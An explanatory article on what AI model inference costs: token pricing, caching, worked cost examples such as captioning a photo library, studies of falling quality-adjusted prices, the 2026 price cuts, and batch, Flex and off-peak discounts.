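# Cheap AI inference and personal tasks: what falling prices make worth building

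## What does it cost to have a model do one small task?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a reply, such as a summary, a translation or a caption for an attached photo. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of writing. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. Each request costs a little money, which the customer pays.

Most people use these models through a chat window such as ChatGPT, on a free plan or a monthly subscription. Software can send requests to the models and receive replies through an API (application programming interface). A script that processes a folder of receipts, for example, uses the API, and its owner pays by the amount of text sent and received. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish their API prices, so anyone can work out the price of a small job before running it.

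### Tokens

AI providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text. Software called a tokenizer cuts text into these chunks before the model processes it. A common English word is usually one token, while a long or rare word takes several. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token, so a 300-word letter is about 400 tokens. Anthropic also estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF form.

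These figures are rough because each developer builds its own tokenizer and sometimes changes it. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran the same long prompt through Anthropic's newest small model and the one before it. The prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens on the new model, a difference that comparing only the price per token would miss.

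Models also convert pictures and sound into tokens. Google's live translation model uses 25 tokens for each second of audio, or 1,500 a minute. In October 2024, Willison used a flat 258 tokens per picture in his notes on Google's Gemini models, *185 posts tagged “gemini”*. By May 2026, Google was counting 560 tokens for each picture given to a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro Image. Other providers have their own methods, so a photo's token count on one model only approximates its count on another.

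### Why output costs more than input

Model providers set prices in dollars per million tokens, with one rate for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes). OpenAI and Anthropic currently charge five times as much per output token as per input token.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because of how a model runs. The whole input is available when a request arrives, so the chips can process all of its tokens together in one pass. The model has to produce the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, so a 500-token answer takes roughly 500 passes. In every pass the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training has set) from memory to do a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them. Providers reduce this inefficiency by running many customers' requests in the same pass, but an output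 token still ties up the hardware for longer than an input token.

That explains why output costs more than input, but not how much more. In the price list Willison compiled for a September 2026 post on what he called "a new price war", output cost three times as much as input on xAI's Grok 4.7 and more than eight times as much on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Commercial choices probably explain much of the difference.

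Many recent models work through a problem in text that the user may never see before they answer. Providers bill this text, called reasoning tokens, as output. Google's sheet labels its output price "including thinking tokens". Reasoning tokens can easily outnumber the tokens in the answer. Willison tests models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a prompt of 27 tokens. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the drawing cost him 0.09 cents at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, where the model produced 67,647 output tokens. Users pay for reasoning tokens even if the model never gives an answer. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, twice hit its limit of 128,000 output tokens while still reasoning about the pelican, and each attempt cost Willison $2.56.

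Caching can reduce the cost of sending the same text repeatedly, such as two pages of instructions ahead of every email a tool sorts. The provider stores the intermediate results from running the model over those pages and reuses them for later requests. On most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input rate to read cached text. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input rate for five minutes or twice the input rate for an hour. Sending the same text twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 times the base price, compared with 2 times without caching. The hour-long option saves money only if the text is sent at least three times within the hour.

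### The formula

For a single request with nothing cached, the charge is

cost = input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate

with reasoning tokens counted as output. Since the sheets quote rates per million tokens, the result needs dividing by a million. OpenAI states the same formula with a third term, cached input tokens × cached-input rate, for the part of the request that the provider has in store.

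Anthropic's worked example shows how much caching can matter. A coding session on Claude Opus 5 reads 50,000 tokens at $5 per million and writes 15,000 at $25 per million, so the input costs 25 cents and the output 37.5 cents. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input cost falls to 7 cents and the output cost stays the same.

The price per token can rise with the length of the prompt. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, so that research paper of 125,000 tokens would cost about 6 cents to read. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, keeps its lower rate up to 272,000 tokens, so the same paper would cost a little over 1 cent. Ordinary household tasks fall far below both thresholds.

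### Seventy thousand photos

Take somebody with 70,000 photos on a hard drive who wants a short description of each, so that a search for "dog on beach" finds the right one. Assume 258 input tokens per photo, the 2024 Gemini figure, and 100 output tokens, which is about 75 words of description. The whole library then comes to

- 70,000 × 258 = 18.06 million input tokens
- 70,000 × 100 = 7 million output tokens

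In October 2024 Google sold a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, for $0.0375 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading the photos (18.06 million tokens) would have cost $0.68 and writing the descriptions (7 million tokens) would have cost $1.05, for a total of $1.73.

In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison calculated that having a model describe all 68,000 photos in his library would cost $1.68, at 260 input tokens and a 100-token description per photo. He had earlier calculated that the input tokens for a single image cost 0.00097 cents, and wondered whether he had made a mistake, but the figure was correct.

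GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). With the same token counts, the photos would cost 18.06 × $0.10 = $1.81 to read and 7 × $0.50 = $3.50 to describe, or $5.31 in total. OpenAI's half-price rate for slower processing would reduce that to $2.65. The actual bill would differ somewhat because OpenAI counts image tokens differently from Gemini 1.5. Reasoning could change it much more. If the model generated 1,000 reasoning tokens before each description, the total would be about $40.

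For this job, the 2026 model known for its low price costs three times as much as the 2024 model. Google's cheapest rate has also gone up. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a price guide from an AI software vendor, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the lowest-priced Gemini model in late October 2026, at $0.10 and $0.40.

Some small tasks were already nearly free in 2024. In October, Willison needed to add up figures scattered across twelve emails. He recorded his screen for 35 seconds, gave the video to a Gemini model and got the numbers back as structured data for less than a tenth of a cent. The $1.73 cost of captioning a photo library was not what kept people from doing it that year, so a further fall in price would not have changed their minds.

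The main change since then is in the quality this sort of money buys. In 2024 a buyer who wanted a stronger model for the photos could have used GPT-4o, which then cost $2.50 and $10 per million input and output tokens, and the job would have come to about $115. Small models have since improved a great deal. Willison, a heavy user, lists only two OpenAI models that have ever been cheaper than Luna, both from 2025, and calls them "far weaker", though he gives no measurements. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna and a tenth as much as the previous Haiku. In October 2026, *价格暴降90%，多项测试超GPT-6 Luna！Anthropic最便宜模型来了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported Anthropic's results on a test of operating a computer across several applications. The new Haiku completed 72.4% of the tasks and the old one 15.7%. Anthropic ran the test itself, at a reasoning setting that may cost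 more than the default, and using software is a very different task from describing a beach photo. Still, a flattering choice of test probably doesn't explain so large an improvement at a tenth of the price per token.

### What three everyday tasks cost now

Sellers usually offer a range of models, from the most capable, called frontier models, down to cheaper and faster ones. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the top and GPT-6.2 Sol in the middle, with GPT-6 Luna still on sale as the small model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of its frontier model, and its middle and small models are Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic charges the same input and output rates as OpenAI at all three levels. Cached rates differ only between the frontier models, at $0.40 for Astra and $0.20 for Fable.

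The costs in the table rest on estimated token counts:

- Summarising one email takes 600 input tokens (a message of about 400 words, plus instructions) and 100 output tokens.
- Transcribing one handwritten page takes 1,000 input tokens for the image and instructions, and 400 output tokens for 300 words of text. The image allowance is generous beside Google's 560, because handwriting needs a sharp picture.
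- Answering one long question takes 1,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens, of which 4,000 are reasoning and 2,000 are a 1,500-word answer.

| Model | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | One email | One handwritten page | One long question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier: GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.40 / $0.20 | $40.00 | 0.88 cents | 2.4 cents | 24.8 cents |
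| Middle: GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 0.22 cents | 0.6 cents | 6.2 cents |
| Small: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 0.011 cents | 0.03 cents | 0.31 cents |

The choice of model affects the cost far more than any error in the estimates. A frontier model costs 80 times as much as a small one for the same tokens. The photo library that costs $5.31 on Luna would cost $106 on Sol and $424 on Astra. Twenty emails a day for a year cost about 80 cents on the small model and $64 on the frontier one.

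The cost estimates for the email and the handwritten page assume no reasoning, which is optimistic for models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, where users can't switch reasoning off. Every 1,000 reasoning tokens add 0.05 cents on a small model, 1 cent on a mid-sized one and 4 cents on a frontier one, so even a little reasoning can make the email cost several times as much.

Prices also change quickly, both up and down. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, recorded a string of cuts between June and October 2026. Morph's guide, however, listed Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, at $2 and $10 until the end of November and $4 and $20 from 1 December, which would raise the cost of the long question from 6.2 cents to 12.4 cents. Anyone budgeting a real job should check the provider's current prices, including charges for tools. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10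 per thousand web searches, or one cent each. That is about three times what a small model charges for the entire long answer, and the text that the search returns is also billed as input.

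## How fast have prices fallen, and for what quality?

Captioning the photo library costs about three times as much on GPT-6 Luna as on the cheap 2024 model, but Luna is much better, so the two costs aren't directly comparable.

A token price applies to one model, while the fixed-quality price is the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance at a given time. Token prices can stay the same while the fixed-quality price falls sharply, because sellers often release a better model at the old price instead of cutting the old model's price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programs access to hundreds of models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, changed price in only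 1.8% of weekly observations, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Pricing a fixed level of quality

To measure a fixed-quality price, researchers pick a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and find the cheapest available model that reaches it. They repeat the search for later dates.

Appenzeller (2024) made an early estimate of this kind in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He tracked the price of models that score 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could reach that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached it for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or an average of tenfold a year.

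Epoch AI, a research institute, applied the method to six benchmarks in March 2025. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. These were the successive record-low prices for matching it:

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
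| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Each price is an average of the input and output prices, weighted 3:1. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these prices, and its slope corresponds to a 40-fold fall per year.

The price fell less evenly than the line shows. It dropped by a factor of almost 300 in the first fourteen months and by one cent in the next seven. A model also only has to do a little better than chance to match GPT-4 on this test. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the standard error on Epoch's own scores is around 3 percentage points.

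Across all the benchmarks and score levels, Epoch found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. Using only data from 2024 onwards, the median rose to 200. The 900 figure seems to be for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions. It is based on four prices within seven months, which fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives roughly 900, but no price in the data fell that far in a year.

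### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used, including its reasoning tokens, by the lowest price on offer at the time. They dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation to the rest:

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

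Here β₂ is the yearly change in cost among models that perform equally well. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition math problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, it fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 per year, but that estimate uses only 13 data points. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility that the cost rose.

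These rates are lower than Epoch's partly because they count all the tokens. Newer models tend to write more tokens per question, so the bill falls more slowly than the price per token. Epoch left out reasoning models for this reason. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the test. In the trend with the largest gap, the cost fell by a factor of 200 a year and the price per token by a factor of 400. Even the lower of those rates is far above a factor of 5 a year.

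Gundlach and colleagues also point to their later starting date, April 2024, which leaves out the first rapid price cuts. That explanation fits badly with Epoch's finding that prices fell fastest after January 2024. The number of models probably matters more. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many per benchmark, so one unusually cheap model would affect their trend line less.

How fast prices fall also depends heavily on the level of quality. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group and 1.7 in the bottom group. This may be because a new level of performance starts with one expensive seller and gets cheaper as rivals arrive, while older levels have already had their biggest price drops. Demirer and colleagues found a rate similar to the top group's for models as good as GPT-4, measured by an index of eight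 benchmarks. The cheapest input price at that level fell a thousandfold in two years, or by a factor of about 32 a year.

The slowest quality-adjusted estimate comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The price index in its *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. It probably fell more slowly than the others because it covers language models in general, including many that a price-conscious buyer wouldn't choose. Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they included the dominated models, prices fell by a factor of 3.8 a year instead of 5.3 on the science questions, and 7.0 instead of 11.7 on the mathematics.

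*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into three tiers by input price, without holding quality fixed, and measures how quickly the price fell in each. The price halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. The title compares these rates with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The fits are poor, explaining 19% of the variation in the cheapest tier and 31% in the middle. Sorting by price also means that no tier can show the whole fall, because a model line that gets cheap enough leaves its tier.

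| Study | What it priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens, at a fixed MMLU score | 2021 to 2024 | 10 times |
| Epoch AI | Tokens, at fixed scores on six benchmarks | up to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run, at equal performance | April 2024 to October 2025 | about 5 to 12 times |
| Demirer and colleagues | Input tokens, at GPT-4's index score | two years, within 2023 to 2025 | about 32 times |
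| OECD | Language models generally, adjusted for quality | January 2024 to April 2026 | 2 times |
| Du | Input tokens by price tier, quality not fixed | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6 to 1.9 times, no trend for flagships |

The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues are the most useful guide because they cover the cost of a whole task, which is what users pay for. Work that needs a strong model has been getting perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper a year, while work that weak models could already do, probably including photo captions, has been getting cheaper much more slowly.

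### Prices in 2026

None of these studies covers the summer of 2026, when the large American developers started cutting prices every few weeks. Prices rose at the start of the year. In April, gentic.news reported that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5.5, would cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, charted Google's prices rising too, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $2 and $12, still cost less than half as much as its American rivals.

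Chinese developers cut prices first. DeepSeek reduced the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xiaomi followed with cuts of up to 99%. In June, Google lowered its entry-level subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026), so people who don't use an API also got a price cut.

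OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 family on 26 June, with Sol at the top, Terra in the middle and Luna as the small model. Five weeks later it cut Luna's price by 80%. Woolf sets out most of what followed in a dated timeline. The August cut to Sol was a promotion running until at least 21 November, according to a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. For the autumn, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) gives the new Terra price, and overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) lists the latest frontier models. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens:

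| Date | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 |
| 22 September | Luna, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| 22 September | Sol, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 | $4 / $20 | $2 / $10 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus, from 5 to 5.5 | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 |
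| Late October | Terra, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 | $2 / $12 | $1 / $5 |
| November | GPT-6 Astra to 6.2, Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | $10 / $50 | $8 / $40 |

At the token counts used above, processing the photo library would have cost $60 on Luna in June, $12 after the July cut and $5.31 from September. The July cut is the clearest price comparison in the list because the model stayed the same.

The September cut to Sol shows that token prices can also understate how far the price of a given quality has fallen. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a "dud" for its performance, and OpenAI replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same input and output rates. He judges the replacement comparable to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, which went on sale on 3 September at five times the price. If he is right, the fixed-quality price near the frontier fell fivefold in under four weeks. This is one programmer's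 impression, but he uses these models heavily.

By the end of November the cuts had slowed and some prices were going up. overfeed.news recorded the listed price of 374 paid models on OpenRouter every day that month and counted 129 cuts and 123 increases. Open-weight models accounted for 96% of the changes. None of Anthropic's listed models changed price, and Google had scheduled an increase for Gemini 4 Argon to start on 1 December.

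### What pushed prices down

A model that does the same work with fewer parameters costs less to run, because the chips fetch less data from memory for each output token. Appenzeller noted that by late 2024 a model with one billion parameters could outperform a three-year-old model with 175 billion. He gives training on much more text as a major reason. Developers can also use a design called mixture of experts, in which a large model uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, known as quantisation, cuts the data the chips must fetch by a factor of four.

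Better software gets more work out of the same chips. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's engineers explain that chips sit idle when data moves inefficiently or one step has to wait for another. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the kernels, the low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), this work helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Franzen reports that OpenAI also attributed its September price cuts to better inference and caching. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing power than Opus 5.

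Together, a 20% saving and a 15% improvement in efficiency would reduce costs by about 30%, far less than 80%. OpenAI mentions other improvements, such as routing requests so that the hardware stays busy, but gives no numbers for them. Even so, it's hard to believe that the cost of running Luna fell by 80% in the five weeks after its announcement.

Competition probably explains much of the rest. Woolf points to a chart that OpenAI published with the July cut, comparing models by quality and cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro in that comparison. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) also linked the cut to cheaper Chinese rivals and customers who were growing wary of their AI bills.

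Open-weight models increase this pressure because any company with the hardware can sell access to them, and a host can't charge much more than its costs when many others sell the same model. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 models were each available from at least ten of them.

Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by assuming that the prices of open-weight models track the cost of running them. They found that these prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year at equal performance. Using an outside estimate that chips get 30% cheaper a year for the same amount of computing, they credit the rest of the fall, a factor of a little over 3 a year, to better models and software. On the mathematics problems, prices fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all models and 4.7 across open-weight ones. The gap could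 be due to developers of closed models giving up profit as rivals caught up, though the two estimates are uncertain enough that their ranges overlap.

Du goes further and estimates that hardware made a slightly negative contribution to the fall in cost, while "total factor productivity" accounted for slightly more than 100% of it. But total factor productivity is whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained. That would include thinner profit margins as well as better software, so the figure can't show that technology caused the fall.

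### Do test scores flatter the cheap models?

A developer can raise a benchmark score without making the model more useful, either by accidentally training on the test questions or by tuning the model for that kind of question. Epoch warns that tuning for benchmarks seems to have become more common since 2024, when the price declines it measured sped up.

The fixed-quality method is especially vulnerable to inflated benchmark scores because it uses the price of the cheapest model that scores above a threshold. Nine of the 21 trends in Epoch's data end with the same model, Microsoft's small Phi 4. If Phi 4's benchmark scores overstate how well it works in practice, those nine trends are too steep.

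Chatbot Arena, one of Epoch's six benchmarks, provides a partial check on whether leaked test questions explain the fall. It has no fixed set of questions to memorise, because people type their own and choose between two anonymous answers. Epoch's fitted price for matching GPT-4's rating there falls by a factor of about 75 a year, compared with 40 on the science questions, so leaked questions can't account for most of the fall. However, people rating answers on Arena may prefer a pleasant one to a correct one.

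Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same index scores, yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025. If the scores captured everything buyers care about, many more would have switched. The closed models may be better in ways the tests miss, or buyers may be paying for a familiar brand, privacy or customer support. Nearly half of the recent use in the data was programming, where a small mistake can do serious harm, so any difference in quality may matter less to someone sorting receipts.

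### Are sellers charging less than it costs them?

Tunguz, a venture investor, argued in May 2026 that AI companies held prices down while cash was plentiful and they wanted customers, then raised them when they needed profits. The year's biggest price cuts came soon after, but they don't refute his argument, because the new prices could also be subsidised. Outsiders can't easily check, since price lists don't show costs. Epoch found no clear evidence that shrinking margins had driven the earlier price falls, but it didn't model the causes.

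The hosts of open-weight models are the best evidence that inference prices are not generally subsidized. They didn't pay to train the models, they have little brand to build, and they still have to cover the cost of their chips. It's hard to see why dozens of them would lose money on every request for years. Some individual prices may still be below cost. An unnamed industry insider told the Global Times that DeepSeek's price was close to the cost of the electricity alone, which would leave almost nothing to pay for the hardware. On OpenRouter, the input price of the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash fell from $0.15 to about $0.02 per million tokens in October and was back at $0.15 by the end of November.

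Temporary prices like that one can distort the studies, because they count only price decreases. Epoch adds a model to a trend only if it is cheaper than every earlier one that qualified. Gundlach and colleagues excluded price increases because they judged that most came from cheap hosts dropping old models. A brief discount would therefore stay in the record as if it had lasted. Buyers do face increases, such as when the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B went from $0.10 to $0.59 per million input tokens on OpenRouter in November.

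When that happens, users of an open-weight model can look for another host, or run the model themselves if they have enough hardware. Users of a closed model have to pay the new price or switch models. For most household jobs, the cost is small either way. If OpenAI returned Luna to its June price, captioning all 70,000 photos would cost $60.

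## Why is work that can wait sold at half price?

Captions for 70,000 old photos are rarely urgent. If the owner will wait up to a day for them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge half the usual price per token for the same model. With this option, called batch processing, the customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. Providers can offer the discount because many of their chips would otherwise sit idle for part of the day.

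### Filling the idle hours

People use chatbots and coding tools mostly while they are awake, so demand drops at night. A provider that wants to answer promptly at the busiest hour needs enough chips for that hour, and it pays for them around the clock.

Suppose a provider needs 100 chips for the busy half of the day and 40 for the quiet half. It pays for all 100 around the clock, or 2,400 chip-hours a day, and uses 1,680. At $3 per chip-hour the bill is $7,200, so live customers have to pay about $4.29 for every hour they use to cover it. The other 720 hours cost the provider almost the same whether or not anyone uses them. Selling them at half the live rate would bring in about $1,540 a day. The main extra expense is electricity, perhaps $70 if each chip draws a kilowatt.

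Dborin, in *Behind the Stack, Ep 10*, explains how to build such a service. He is a founder of Doubleword, a company that sells batch inference, so he has an interest in the idea, but the method is simple:

1. A queue receives each request and notes its deadline.
2. The queue passes the request to the chips with a low-priority label. The software that runs the model serves live requests first and fits low-priority ones into whatever room is left.
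3. If live traffic picks up, the low-priority requests wait.
4. When a request gets close to its deadline, after 23 and a half hours for example, the queue raises it to normal priority so that it finishes in time.

When work can wait, the provider can also group requests that begin with the same text and process that text once. It can save more by renting chips that their owner may take back at short notice, which cost $1 an hour instead of $3 in Dborin's example. An interruption would ruin a live conversation, but a batch request can run again later.

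Electricity companies have the same problem. Storing power is expensive, so a utility has to build enough plants for its busiest evening and leave some of them idle at 3 a.m. Economists recommend peak-load pricing, which charges peak customers for the plants, because their demand is the reason the company needs so many, and charges off-peak customers little more than the cost of fuel. Batch processing gives the seller more freedom than a cheap night rate because the provider picks the hour, and can use a quiet ten minutes at midday as well as the small hours. Some utilities have a similar arrangement, offering customers a discount for letting the company switch their water heaters on and off.

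Idle chips explain why there is a discount but not why it is exactly half. OpenAI introduced its batch discount in 2024. Willison noted in *OpenAI Batch API* that it made GPT-3.5 Turbo cheaper than Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for anyone prepared to wait a few hours. By that October, when Anthropic launched its own version, three companies were offering 50% (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic*). They still do, although token prices, chips and software have changed a great deal. A discount that followed costs would have varied over time and between companies, so this one is probably a round number that rivals copied. It also lets a provider win price-conscious customers without cutting the price for people in a hurry.

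### The terms

The providers publish their conditions in OpenAI's *Batch API*, Anthropic's *Batch processing*, Google's *Batch API* and Google Cloud's *Batch inference*. Google has two sets of conditions because it sells the same models through a simple service for developers and a larger one for businesses.

| Service | Discount | Time limit | If the work isn't finished | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
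| OpenAI | 50% | 24 hours | OpenAI cancels the rest, returns the finished answers and charges for those | Most |
| Anthropic | 50% | 24 hours; most batches take under an hour | Unfinished requests expire | All active models |
| Google, for developers | 50% | Target of 24 hours, cut-off at 48 | The job expires and returns nothing | Many Gemini models |
| Google Cloud | 50% | Up to 72 hours in the queue, then 24 hours to run | Google cancels the rest and charges only for finished requests | Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 |

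Most batches finish long before their time limits, but finishing on time is not guaranteed. Anthropic warns that more requests may expire when demand is high, which is when idle chips are scarce. With Google's developer service, a job that misses the 48-hour cut-off has to start again, so it makes sense to split a big job into smaller ones.

Batch processing also takes more work than sending ordinary requests. The customer writes a file with one request per line, uploads it, checks back until the job is done and downloads a file of answers. The answers may come back in a different order, so each request needs a label to match its answer to the right photo or letter.

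The size limits can be awkward for pictures. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 requests per batch, but it also limits each file to 200 MB. A photo shrunk to 100 KB takes about 133 KB once encoded as text, so the library's 70,000 photos would fill 47 files, when the request limit alone would require only two. Google's 2 GB limit would reduce the 47 files to five. OpenAI suggests putting links to the images in the file instead, but that only works if the images are already online, and most people's family photos aren't.

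Mistakes also take longer to find. Anthropic reports badly formed requests only after the whole batch has ended, and it recommends sending a single request the normal way first. It is also sensible to try ten or twenty items before submitting the rest, because a badly worded instruction produces thousands of bad captions without triggering an error.

Anyone sending diaries or family letters may also care how long the provider keeps them. OpenAI deletes batch results after 30 days unless the customer chooses a shorter period. Anthropic keeps them available for 29 days, and Google for six weeks.

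### Half price while you wait

Since April 2026, Google has sold a cheaper tier called Flex that doesn't use the files (Loher and Hassan Harrirou, 2026, *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*). The customer adds one setting to an ordinary request, keeps the connection open and pays half price. Google's *Flex inference* gives a target of 1 to 15 minutes for an answer.

Google's Flex requests run on spare capacity, and Google can drop them if live traffic rises. The customer's program then gets an error and has to try again. Google won't automatically move the request to the full-price service, so the customer doesn't get a surprise bill. OpenAI also has a Flex tier, at the same prices as its batch service. It is still in beta and covers fewer models. OpenAI doesn't charge for requests it turns away for lack of capacity. One developer who used the tier reported outages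 lasting a whole day.

Google also sells a faster Priority tier, which costs 75% to 100% more than the standard one and protects requests from being dropped at busy times. A request that costs 1 cent at the standard rate costs half a cent on Flex and up to 2 cents on Priority, and the same model answers it on every tier. Dborin's company, Doubleword, has a tier between live and batch. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists a million output tokens at $3.96 for live requests, $2.97 for the slower "async" tier and $1.98 for batch.

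### Prices that depend on the hour

DeepSeek varies its prices by time of day, as electricity companies do. It first tried this in February 2025, when it cut prices between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time by 50% for its V3 model and 75% for R1, according to The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%*. By the summer of 2026 it was charging a flat rate again.

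On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek (2026) brought back peak and off-peak rates, with off-peak at half the peak price. Peak hours are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, which is the Chinese office day with a lunch break. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that DeepSeek later moved weekends to the cheaper rate.

Even DeepSeek's new off-peak rates were more than double the flat rates it had charged the week before. According to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, the price per million output tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak and $0.66 off-peak for V4-Flash, and from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak and $1.98 off-peak for V4-Pro. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". Peak-load pricing theory predicts that a company short of chips will raise prices most in its busiest hours, as DeepSeek did.

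paddo (2026), in *The Token Price Became a Timetable*, compares the scheme to electricity pricing and works out who benefits from it. American office workers never pay the peak rate, while customers in Brisbane, where the blogger lives, pay it for most of the afternoon. Journal du Net's *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est* (2026) points out that the peak hours cut the French working day in two.

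Personal projects are different because people tend to do them in the evening. In New York in winter, DeepSeek's peak hours are 8 to 11 p.m. and 1 to 5 a.m., from Sunday evening to Friday morning. A New Yorker who scheduled a job for 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, reasonably expecting lower prices at night, would pay double. A batch service avoids this problem because the provider chooses when to run the job.

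### Combining batch and cache discounts

A job that sends the same text repeatedly may also qualify for the cache discount, which on many models takes 90% off the input price of that text. If both discounts apply, the customer pays 5% of the normal input price for the repeated text (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05).

Whether they do both apply depends on the provider:

- Anthropic allows it. Shortly after the launch in October 2024, Willison passed on confirmation that customers could get close to 95% off.
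- Google Cloud combines the discounts on supported models from Gemini 3 onwards. On Gemini 2.5 the customer gets the 90% cache discount and nothing more.
- Google's developer service charges its standard caching rate when a batch request reuses stored text.
- OpenAI's Flex tier gives batch prices with a further discount for cached text.
- DeepSeek halves its cache price off-peak along with everything else. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists cached input for V4-Pro at $0.022 per million tokens off-peak and $0.044 at peak.

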